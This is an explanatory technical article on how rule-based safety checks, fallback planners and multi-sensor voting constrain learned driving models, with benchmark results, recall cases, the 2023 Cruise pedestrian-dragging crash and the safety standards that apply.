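Only the speed and steering rules work without the network's description of the scene. If the network mistakes a red light for a green one, the red-light rule imposes no limit. If the network is unsure, the rule imposes a weaker limit instead of forcing an abrupt stop. This avoids hard braking for lights that don't exist, but the car also brakes less for a red light that is hard to make out than for a clear one.

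### The corridor around the planned path

The collision rule is the most complex of the five. It applies only to obstacles within a corridor around the planned waypoints. A fixed box in front of the car would be simpler to check, but it would make the car brake unnecessarily on bends. A road that curves with a radius of 50 m has shifted sideways by about 4 m at a distance of 20 m, so the box would cover the oncoming lane or a row of parked cars.

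The corridor narrows when the waypoints show a sustained move to one side, because the model is then probably driving around the obstacle and a wide corridor would keep the car waiting behind it. However, if the model plans to pass a parked lorry with too little room, its own plan narrows the corridor that should reveal the mistake.

The rule receives obstacle data through two channels. One takes the network's camera detections and adds their speed from radar. The other uses radar alone and treats any solid object in the corridor as an obstacle, whatever its class, so it can find animals or debris that the detector never learned to recognise. The guard applies the stricter of the two results. It also keeps confirmed obstacles in memory for a short time in case they briefly disappear.

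Radar detects so many harmless roadside objects that a car braking for all of them would hardly move. The corridor filters out most of these, but it doesn't exclude metal drain covers in the lane or bridges above it, whose returns on a real radar can resemble those of an obstacle. Simulated radar usually produces fewer spurious detections, so the radar channel would probably cause more false alarms on a real road than in the tests.

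For an obstacle that is stationary or moving away, the required distance is

*v*²/(2*a*) − *w*²/(2*b*) + *vδ*,

where *v* and *w* are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, *a* and *b* their assumed braking rates, and *δ* the delay before the brakes act. This is the RSS following distance without the acceleration during the response time. Leaving out the acceleration is reasonable because the guard blocks the throttle whenever there is an obstacle in the corridor that isn't clearly pulling away.

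For an approaching obstacle, the rule uses the closing speed, which is *v* + *w* for two cars driving towards each other. The required distance is (*v* + *w*)²/(2*a*) + (*v* + *w*)*δ*. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s would need 220 m between them, compared with 136 m under RSS. The guard is therefore likely to block most attempts to pass an obstacle using the oncoming lane while another car is approaching.

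### One correction worked by hand

The remaining rules for throttle and brake compare the car's speed with √(2*ad*), the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance *d*. The upper limit on *u* is

(√(2*ad*) − *v*)/*c*,

where the constant *c* converts a difference in speed into a pedal position. The software keeps the result between −1 and 1. The steering limit is *AL*/(*kv*²), where *A* is the highest permitted sideways acceleration, *L* the distance between the axles and *k* the angle of the front wheels at full steering. A fixed minimum keeps the limit from becoming too small at high speed.

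Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) in a 50 km/h zone and must stop for a red light within 20 m. The network assigns a probability of 1 to the light being red. The invented constants are *a* = 4 m/s², *c* = 5 m/s, *A* = 3 m/s², *L* = 2.9 m and *k* = 0.6 radians.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | (12.65 − 15)/5 | *u* at most −0.47 |
| Speed limit | (13.9 − 15)/5 | *u* at most −0.22 |
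| Steering | 3 × 2.9/(0.6 × 15²) | *s* between −0.064 and 0.064 |

The model outputs a command for gentle acceleration and a slight turn, with *u* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.10. The guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all the rules, *u* = −0.47 and *s* = 0.064. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues formulate this step as a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. Because each rule limits only one of the two numbers, solving it gives the same result as clamping each number to its strictest limit. If the model had output *u* = −0.6 and *s* = 0.05, the guard would have changed nothing.

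The clamped steering makes the car run wide at first. Once the car slows to 12 m/s, the limit rises to 0.10 and the car can follow the model's steering command in full.

The formula doesn't guarantee a stop at the chosen point, although Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe these corrections as safe by construction. At the safe speed, the limit on *u* is zero, which rules out throttle but doesn't require braking. The car must exceed the safe speed before the rule makes it brake, so it always brakes a little late. If full braking gives 8 m/s² and weaker braking is proportional to the command, the car in the example overruns its stopping point by nearly 4 m. The rule measures the distance to a point short of the stop line, and the gap between that point and the line has to be longer than the overrun.

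### Results on familiar and unfamiliar routes

The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 short routes in the CARLA simulator with 17 kinds of rare hazard. The routes form 100 pairs, and both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same stretch of road. One uses objects and layouts like those in the training data, while the other changes their appearance and arrangement. The difference between a model's results on the two routes shows how much it depends on training on similar scenes.

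| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful routes | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The driving score measures progress along the route, with a deduction for each infraction, while the success rate is the share of routes the car completes without an infraction. On unfamiliar scenes, the guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points but hardly changed the driving score, because a car loses points for stalling as well as for colliding.

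The figures without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, but Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded model themselves. Both used the same network weights, though differences between the two set-ups could account for part of the change. A generally more favourable set-up should also have raised the results on familiar routes, but those fell, so the guard probably caused much of the gain. Running both versions on the same computers would show how much.

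Each half of the benchmark consisted of 100 routes driven three times, so the percentages can be converted into runs.

| Collision on unfamiliar routes | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 6.3% (19 runs) | 3.0% (9 runs) |
| With a fixed part of the scene | 15.0% (45 runs) | 7.7% (23 runs) |
| With a vehicle | 4.7% (14 runs) | 3.3% (10 runs) |

The reduction in collisions with fixed parts of the scene is the most convincing. The difference of four vehicle collisions could easily be due to chance, and even the pedestrian figures are small. The three runs on each route are also not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

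However, the share of runs in which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts increased by 5 to 8 percentage points. A run can be too slow and still count as a success, since the shares of slow and successful runs add up to far more than 100%. Slow driving would matter more on a real road, where other drivers may run into a car that brakes or stops for no obvious reason.

On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of scenes that TFv6 handles well, the guard also lowered the success rate, from 99.0% to 94.8%. If all failures were equally bad, the guard would be worthwhile only if the share of unfamiliar scenes exceeded about 9%, going by the loss on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, or about 28%, going by the loss on Bench2Drive. But a car that waits too long is usually a much smaller problem than one that hits a pedestrian, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should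 treat the two as different kinds of outcome.

In one run, the model accelerated towards an unfamiliar object, and in another towards a wall painted to look like open road. The radar channel detected both obstacles, and the guard stopped the car. In another run, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane. No permitted command would have kept the car moving, so the car stood still until the time ran out. The guard cannot find a way around an obstacle if the model hasn't planned one.

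A rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes. Much of the remaining gap therefore likely comes from the model's failures in recognition or planning, which stricter limits on its commands can't correct.

### Designs that supply another path

A rule layer that can plan can do more than slow the car down. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) built an early system of this kind, *SafetyNet*, at Toyota's Woven Planet and tested it on public roads. Its network learned to plan from 300 hours of human driving. The network takes in a list of perceived objects, a detailed map and a route rather than raw sensor data, so the system isn't fully end-to-end.

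SafetyNet tests each planned path in three ways:

- **Physics.** The vehicle must be able to follow the path without exceeding limits on acceleration, jerk, curvature and the rate of steering.
- **Law.** The path must not run a red light or stop sign, violate another driver's right of way or leave the drivable area.
- **Collisions.** The path must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users or come too close to them in distance or time.

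If the network's path fails any test, the software generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It applies the same tests to the alternatives and picks the one closest to the network's path. The car can therefore follow a lane past a hazard when the network's path is unusable, instead of only braking along that path.

Vitelli and colleagues replayed 80 hours of recorded driving in a simulator. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 miles.

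| Event | Network alone | With rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Much slower than the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The rule layer prevented 95% of collisions and made the ride smoother, although the car fell behind the human driver more often. It kept collisions low even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which performed badly without it. More training data also reduced collisions, but slowly.

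The car still had one collision every 217 miles, though the strict definition of a collision includes coming within 5 cm of the edge of the road. The simulation also made the task easier, because other vehicles adjusted their speed to avoid the car and the rule layer received the same recorded objects that the simulator used to count collisions. An object missing from the recording could cause neither a failed check nor a counted collision, so the test can't measure how well the system handles perception errors.

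During more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, the rule layer was in control about 7.9% of the time, so it was a routine part of the driving. In the simulator, common reasons for rejecting a path were that the network cut corners or underestimated the size of large vehicles.

Choosing the alternative closest to the network's path preserves as much of the learned behaviour as possible, but it can keep the car near the limit of what the rules allow. In one simulated failure, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line. SafetyNet had no rule for the distance to the edge of the lane, so every path up to that point had passed its checks. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback path left too little room between the two vehicles.

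### A second planner for risky situations

Janssen and colleagues replace the learned path with one from a complete second planner when the risk becomes too high. TransFuser++ normally drives, while a separate component adds up the risk along its path from other road users, lane markings, forbidden lanes, intersections and the roadside. If the highest value exceeds 0.7, a planner based on model predictive control takes over. It repeatedly calculates the best path over the next few seconds using a model of how the car moves.

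Traffic rules with priorities determine many of the risk values. By default, the car has right of way at an intersection. A red light overrides this, as does an ambulance that is less than 20 m from the intersection or will probably enter it within ten seconds. Without right of way, the risk inside the intersection is about 4, far above the threshold, so the second planner takes over and can stop the car. A planned path into an oncoming lane adds 3 to the risk, which also always triggers a switch to the second planner.

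The researchers tested the design in 160 simulated situations in which a car or an ambulance ran a red light. They varied its speed, the intersection and the distance at which the situation began.

| Collision | TransFuser++ | TransFuser++ with second planner | TFv6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| With the roadside | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The second planner prevented most collisions with the other vehicle but caused seven new ones. In each, it chose a path away from the vehicle that needed more steering than the car could manage at that moment, so the car left its lane and hit a tree or a fence. Testing whether the car can follow a path is therefore as important for a fallback planner as for the learned model.

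TransFuser++ had 12 collisions of both kinds combined with the second planner, whereas the newer TFv6 had 8 without it. In this test, improving the learned model therefore achieved at least as much as adding rules to the older one. TFv6 may still benefit from a rule layer, since the command guard improved its results on Fail2Drive. The comparison also covers only one kind of hazard, and Janssen and colleagues did not test TFv6 with the second planner.

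The design is some way from use in a car. Its risk component took other vehicles' speeds and lanes, the map, and the difference between cars and ambulances directly from the simulator. The software also ran slower than real time. The path from TransFuser++ reaches only 12.5 m ahead, so the risk check extends no further. A car braking at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance only from about 40 km/h or less, even with no reaction time.

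### What NVIDIA and Waymo publish

Researchers report how their rule layers performed, mostly in simulation. NVIDIA and Waymo describe theirs in company documents but don't say how often the layers intervene, how many collisions they prevent or how many interventions are unnecessary. SafetyNet reports that its rule layer intervened during 7.9% of driving time, and neither company gives a comparable figure.

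In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA combines an end-to-end model with a "classical" safety stack. The system is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it at all times. In NVIDIA's diagram of the general arrangement (2025), a modular stack with its own perception, prediction and planning runs alongside the end-to-end model. Guardrails check for anomalies and uncertainty, and the car then follows either the validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

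This arrangement could avoid two weaknesses of the command guard, because the modular stack can supply another path and its perception need not repeat the end-to-end model's mistakes. However, the two systems are less independent if they share sensors or training data. A full second driving system is also much harder to verify than five limits on a command.

In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani points out that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Euro NCAP tests emergency braking and lane keeping, but also how well the car protects people in a crash, so the award doesn't show how much the classical stack contributed. NVIDIA also cites certificates, but these cover development processes, the operating system and the safety of complex electronics, so they don't show the stack's contribution either. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi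 and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a newer pairing of its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, but again gives no results for the checks.

Waymo argues that end-to-end models need such a check. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo says its validation layer, which it calls a hard backstop, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

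A learned validator may recognise dangerous situations that nobody has written a rule for, but outsiders can't work through its decisions as they can with a formula. It may also not be independent of the model it checks. Waymo said in 2025 that its validation layer is separate, but also that the decoder in its foundation model generates both the paths and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the path and the check on it.

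Waymo publishes results for its vehicles as a whole, and claims they have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. These results are much stronger evidence about the complete system than any simulation, but they can't be used to isolate the effect of the validation layer.

### Hard limits in openpilot

The most transparent production example is openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes in many existing car models. Its driving model is a neural network, but all commands pass through a separate device called the panda, which connects the computer to the car's internal network and limits the commands using code that anyone can read. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network.

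The panda controls whether commands reach the car and limits those that do. According to the documentation of opendbc, the project that contains the safety code, the device starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode. It then blocks control messages until the driver switches on cruise control, and blocks them again as soon as the driver presses the brake pedal.

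The limits on the commands give the driver time to react. comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* explains that, under limits based on two international standards, the strongest permitted steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways. This corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so a steering error at the limit would take it to the lane marking in about 0.8 seconds. An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel may be able to correct that, but a distracted one probably can't. openpilot therefore also monitors the driver with a camera.

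On Toyota cars, openpilot also limits its requests to 3.5 m/s² of braking and 1.5 m/s² of acceleration. The braking limit protects the driver from sudden braking for a false obstacle, but it means the car needs 57 m to stop from 20 m/s, twice the distance needed when braking at 7 m/s². In a real emergency, openpilot depends on the driver or the car's own emergency braking.

Because the limits are separate from the model, comma.ai can change the model without rewriting them. In earlier versions, the network predicted where a human driver would go, and a hand-tuned planner computed how to get there. *openpilot 0.10* replaced this arrangement with a new end-to-end architecture, and *openpilot 0.11* describes a model trained entirely in a learned simulation. As hand-written planning disappears, the limits make up a larger share of the system's predictable parts. comma.ai lets others modify the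 safety code, but their versions must pass all the safety tests and may not use the openpilot trademark.

The panda's simplicity depends on having a driver. In a Level 2 system, comma.ai points out, doing nothing is always a safe option because the person at the wheel has to be ready to act. The panda can therefore block a doubtful command without replacing it with a better one. In a driverless car, nobody would be there to steer or brake after a command was blocked.

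## False alarms, shared failures and what safety standards ask

Without a driver to step in, a car has only its model and its check, so its safety depends on how often both fail at once. Suppose each misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. But if 5% of the misses have a cause that affects both, both miss the same object about 51 times in a million, 50 from the shared cause and about 0.9 by coincidence.

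A better check would then hardly help. Halving the check's independent misses lowers the total only from 50.9 to 50.5 in a million, whereas halving the shared misses lowers it to 26.

In this example, the correlation between the two sets of misses is 0.05. Even a correlation of 0.001 would double the rate of joint misses from one in a million to two in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that redundancy makes testing easier only if the correlation is extremely low, and gives evidence that it isn't low enough between networks processing the same sensor's data.

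### Causes that defeat both model and check

| Shared cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt covers a lidar that feeds both | A second type of sensor |
| Weather | Fog shortens the range of camera and lidar | Radar and a lower speed |
| Map | Both treat a closed lane as open | Letting sensors remove ground that the map allows |
| Calibration | A wrong mounting angle shifts every object | Checking the alignment while driving |
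| Training data | Neither network has learned from scooter riders | A hand-written check |
| Timing | Both receive a frozen image | Time stamps on the data |

Calibration errors are hard to notice. If the software has a sensor's heading wrong by 1°, an object 50 m away appears 0.9 m too far to one side, although the sensor works perfectly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that giving more weight to the better sensor can't correct this, because each sensor still appears healthy. Frozen or delayed data cause a similar problem because they are already wrong when the software combines data from the sensors.

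*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a vote among several learned perception models, with a separate path of simpler, non-learned algorithms as a fallback. The vote helps when one model makes an unusual mistake, and the fallback helps when all the models have the same gap in their training. Neither helps if fog has blinded a sensor that the models and the fallback all depend on.

### Voting among three sensors

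How a car combines its channels also determines how often it brakes unnecessarily. The table gives rounded results per million, on the assumption that each channel independently misses one object in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000.

| The car brakes if | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel requests it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two channels requests it | 1 | 2,000 |
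| Both of two channels request it | 2,000 | 1 |
| Any of three channels requests it | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| At least two of three channels request it | 3 | 3 |

Two channels can reduce either misses or false alarms only by increasing the other. The Intel monitor, for example, sharply reduced misses but produced more false alarms. A majority vote among three channels reduces both types of error.

BMW used such a vote in its Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the design with simplified examples. Camera, radar and lidar each have their own channel, which tracks objects and checks for a safe distance, which depends on speed. If at least two channels request emergency braking, the car brakes. A separate "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, so the safety channels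 can stay simple.

The vote also reduces the testing needed. In one example, three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote's miss rate is then 11 in a million. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

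The saving depends on the channels failing independently, which a sample of 1,000 can't establish. If radar and lidar missed the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the vote's miss rate would be about ten times higher, yet 90% of samples of that size would contain no shared miss. Werling and colleagues identify a likely shared cause, which is that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. They therefore estimate performance separately for each type of scenario and model the remaining dependencies. They also train the channels on separate data sets.

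### Mobileye's two channels and the lane problem

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a stricter separation, in which one channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete description of the surroundings and applies the RSS rules to it. Mobileye ran separate test fleets to show that either channel could drive alone, and claimed that validating them separately would take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

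Critics doubted that the savings would be so large. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, objected in a press report carried by MacSurfer that combining the channels adds new ways to fail and more code to test. Yoshida (2018), in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?*, also asked how anyone could validate such a system. The two channels share the car's brakes and the assumptions in RSS. If the assumed grip is higher than the road provides, both channels will accept a gap that is too short.

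By 2025, Mobileye was presenting three sensor types as voters. If any one could make the car brake, unnecessary braking would triple, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). A majority vote avoids this, but it works only for yes-or-no questions. If three systems each draw the lane in a different place, there is no majority, and the average may be a lane that doesn't exist.

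For such cases, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The primary system predicts the lane, and the guardian judges whether that prediction is valid. The car uses the prediction if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise uses the lane predicted by a third system, the fallback.

Suppose each system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, independently of the others. The car uses a wrong lane in three situations:

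- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each happens about once in a million cases, so the total is about three in a million, the same as for a majority vote. The guardian doesn't have to draw a lane itself, which should make it simpler to build than a third predictor.

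The result depends on the guardian rarely rejecting a good lane. If it rejects 5% of them, the car uses the fallback much more often, which adds about 50 wrong lanes per million. A guardian that rejects too many good lanes can therefore do as much damage as a shared failure. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several checker designs, lists related weaknesses, including limited fallbacks and sensitivity to false alarms. It also warns that a team may develop the main and safety perception systems so closely together that both make the same mistakes.

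Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue against feeding all sensors into one network, because it quickly learns to rely on the sensors that are easier to interpret. Its error is then already small, so further training does little to make it learn from the harder ones. They prove this for an artificial example that assumes the sensors' errors are independent. The proof supports training the channels separately, but it can't show that real sensors fail independently.

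### Filtering false alarms over time

A car can also wait for successive frames from a single channel to confirm an object, which delays its reaction slightly. This would eliminate nearly all false alarms if they were independent from frame to frame, but a shadow or a metal plate stays in view and can cause one in every frame. If a detector raises a false alarm every 2.8 hours and 5% of these last long enough to be confirmed, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 56 hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would do so about 180 times a day.

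The delay can also be dangerous. In one of BMW's examples, a stationary car partly blocks the lane, and the channels react late mainly because of filtering over time. Werling and colleagues rule out removing the filter because false braking would increase. They also reject a lower top speed for the whole system because customers could then use it too rarely. Instead, they limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, because a jam there pushes cars into its path.

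A rule can also tolerate errors if it combines many observations sensibly. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) considers how a car can pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane. The condition for passing combines 635 statements about grid cells, such as "there is no motorcycle in this cell". If each check had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely detecting a road user, independently of the others, the car would treat an empty lane as blocked about 6% of the time.

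Fränzle and Hein rewrite such conditions using facts about the world, such as that a car always covers several neighbouring cells. Suppose it covers four and the detector recognises each with 90% probability, again independently. If the rule needs only one occupied cell, it misses the car in 1 of 10,000 cases. Requiring two raises this to 37 in 10,000 but prevents isolated false alarms from triggering the rule. They look for the condition that permits the manoeuvre as often as possible while keeping the rate of wrongly permitted manoeuvres below a fixed limit. In reality, one cause such as glare can hide all four cells at once, so the gain may be much smaller.

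### Recalls for braking without a reason

False alarms also occur in the emergency braking systems of ordinary cars. In February 2022, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unintended braking, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). The Truth About Cars' *The NHTSA is Looking Into Unintended Emergency Brake Activation* reports that the investigation later covered almost three million vehicles. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits.

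*Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) describes Hyundai's case, and Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* covers heavy trucks.

| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes reported | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V, almost 3 million | 1,294 | 31, with 50 injuries overall | Investigation widened |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, over 421,000 | 376 | 4, with 4 alleged injuries | Recall in 2026 |
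| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | Hundreds | 24, with one death reported | Investigation opened in 2023 |
| Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, over 6,000 | 8 | No injuries reported | Recall in 2026 |

In Hyundai's four crashes, a vehicle following closely behind hit the braking car. Hyundai said it had tuned the camera software conservatively. In the Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, both built by Paccar, the software failed to save the radar's mounting position and used a default value, so the truck could brake for a slow or stationary object in the next lane. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the defect.

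These counts can't show whether emergency braking does more harm than good, because they leave out the crashes it prevented. Many drivers also never report a brief, unnecessary braking event.

Some false alarms are less serious. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), NHTSA closed an investigation of nearly 695,000 Teslas in 2026 after reports of phantom braking had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) explains that driver assistance, not emergency braking, slowed these cars by 10 to 20 mph. NHTSA considered the risk low, and software updates had reduced the problem.

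NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking in new US passenger vehicles includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used at roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, automatic braking may not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration. UN Regulation 152, the equivalent for cars in Europe and many other countries, requires manufacturers to design their systems to minimise false reactions.

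Such tests cover known triggers, but a few runs can't reveal an error that occurs once in many hours of driving. Land Line reports that NHTSA has extended the US deadline from 2029 to 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected.

### The Cruise crash and the wrong fallback

A correct alarm can still lead to harm if the fallback is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis of the causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both documents.

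The pedestrian, crossing against the signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car accelerated the whole time she was in its lane because a learned model predicted that she would leave it before the car arrived. A human-driven car then hit her in the next lane and pushed her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
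|---|---|
| −4.8 | Predicted paths suggest that the other car may hit her, but the software doesn't consider collisions between other road users |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
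| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops again with a wheel on her leg |

According to the technical analysis, the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, although it no longer had a reliable track of a pedestrian. A check without object classes can provide this kind of response, but here it came only a quarter of a second before impact.

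The fallback then made the injuries much worse. The collision detector wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, partly because the car's body blocked its lidar's view of the area near the bumper. The software therefore began a programmed pull-over to clear the lane, which dragged the woman 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She had been in view of a side camera. Her legs made a wheel spin, and the software ended the manoeuvre early when it detected the spin, although it did not identify the cause. The car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

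Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Here the safest action was to stay where the car had first stopped, but on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station, a car should normally move on. A fallback therefore needs correct information about where the car is and what has just happened, and perception may have misjudged both a moment earlier.

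After a collision with a person or an unknown object, the rule could block any movement until a human confirms that nobody is under or near the car. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Stopped cars can also cause problems, as when stranded Cruise cars blocked streets and obstructed emergency services before this collision, but a short wait after a possible injury is easy to justify.

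### What the standards cover

The technical analysis of the Cruise crash identified no hardware or software failure. The components worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for the situation. Safety standards treat component failures and inadequate designs separately.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. It gives each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest, or the label QM, which calls only for ordinary quality management. The level depends on how often a hazardous situation arises, how severe the injuries could be and whether someone can still control the situation. The standard takes the description of the intended function as given. If that description doesn't include potholes, a car that hits one at full speed isn't malfunctioning under the standard.

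ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because perception or decision-making is not good enough. Examples are a detector that misses a pedestrian in rain and a pull-over rule that doesn't account for people under the car. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard suggests dividing a limit on the whole vehicle's risk into targets for its components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on machine learning, focusing on data and development tools. Werling and colleagues criticise it for assuming that developers already have the component targets.

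A simple checker helps developers meet the requirements on faults. BMW's voting code is small enough for its tests to execute every line and branch. Such coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on learned weights. But even a correctly programmed vote can be wrong when two sensors miss the same car, so the developers also have to estimate how often that happens.

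Safety requirements are easier to divide between components when a driver is supervising. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which a simple limiter prevents extreme steering and has to meet level D. The part that finds the lane needs only ordinary quality management, because the driver can correct moderate errors. openpilot uses the same division. At Level 3 and above, no driver is ready to correct perception errors immediately, so perception has to meet much stricter requirements.

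UL 4600 takes a broader approach and requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or number of test miles. A checker can support a precise claim, for example that the car stops for any stationary object above a certain height when driving below a certain speed. The safety case must then also justify the claim's assumptions about grip, weather and sensors. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) similarly argues that matching human drivers' failure rate isn't enough, and that companies should state openly which risks they consider reasonable.

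These standards are mostly voluntary, whereas UN regulations are part of vehicle approval in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, originally at up to 60 km/h and since 2023 at up to 130 km/h. It requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use. A BMW team works around the clock to analyse every automated safety stop in the fleet, and it can shut the function down in an area where such stops cluster. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was scheduled for adoption in June 2026. Its draft combines a safety case, tests and monitoring on the road with audits of the manufacturer's safety management.

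### Whether the learned part can meet a lower standard

ISO 26262 allows developers to split a requirement between two channels, so two level B channels can together meet a level D requirement. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) includes a design that splits the requirement as unevenly as possible. The main path, which also provides comfort, needs only ordinary quality management. A second path, with its own reduced perception and planning, must meet level D and is always ready to take over.

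Werling and colleagues argue that this does not work for perception as the standard is written. The standard requires the channels to be sufficiently independent and each channel to meet the original safety requirement by itself. No camera, radar or lidar channel detects every obstacle, so none meets that requirement alone. BMW therefore kept the original level for every channel, even though a software error in one channel would normally not affect the vote. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard and suggest a revised version could allow a numerical analysis instead.

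For missed objects, a checker can justify a lower standard for the learned model, but only as far as the developers can show that the model and the checker fail independently. Suppose the whole system may miss one object in a million, and the checker catches all but one in 1,000 of the model's misses. The model may then miss one object in 1,000. If a shared cause makes the checker fail on 5% of the model's misses, the model may miss only about one object in 51,000.

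## Which principles carry over to other learned controllers

The arithmetic of shared misses applies to any learned controller with a check behind it, whether it steers a car or doses a drug. The designs and crashes in automated driving suggest six conditions for such a check, and engineers can test each of them on other machines:

1. The check is simpler than the task. An engineer can work out its answer by hand for any given input.
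2. The learned part may add caution but not remove it. Whatever the model outputs, it can never permit an action that the fixed rules forbid.
3. The check uses evidence that the model does not control. A wrong output from the model leaves the check's inputs unchanged.
4. A known safe action is always reachable in time. From every permitted state, the fallback ends safely, even with all delays included.
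5. The conditions of the guarantee are written down and watched. Each has a measurement, and a response for when it no longer holds.
6. Every intervention names its rule. The log shows which limit acted and on what values.

Few of the car designs meet all six principles. Intel's monitor nearly meets the one on caution, since its networks can't delete clear lidar evidence of an obstacle. Cruise's car lacked a safe fallback after its collision. Gelotte recorded too little data to trace his arbiter's corrections.

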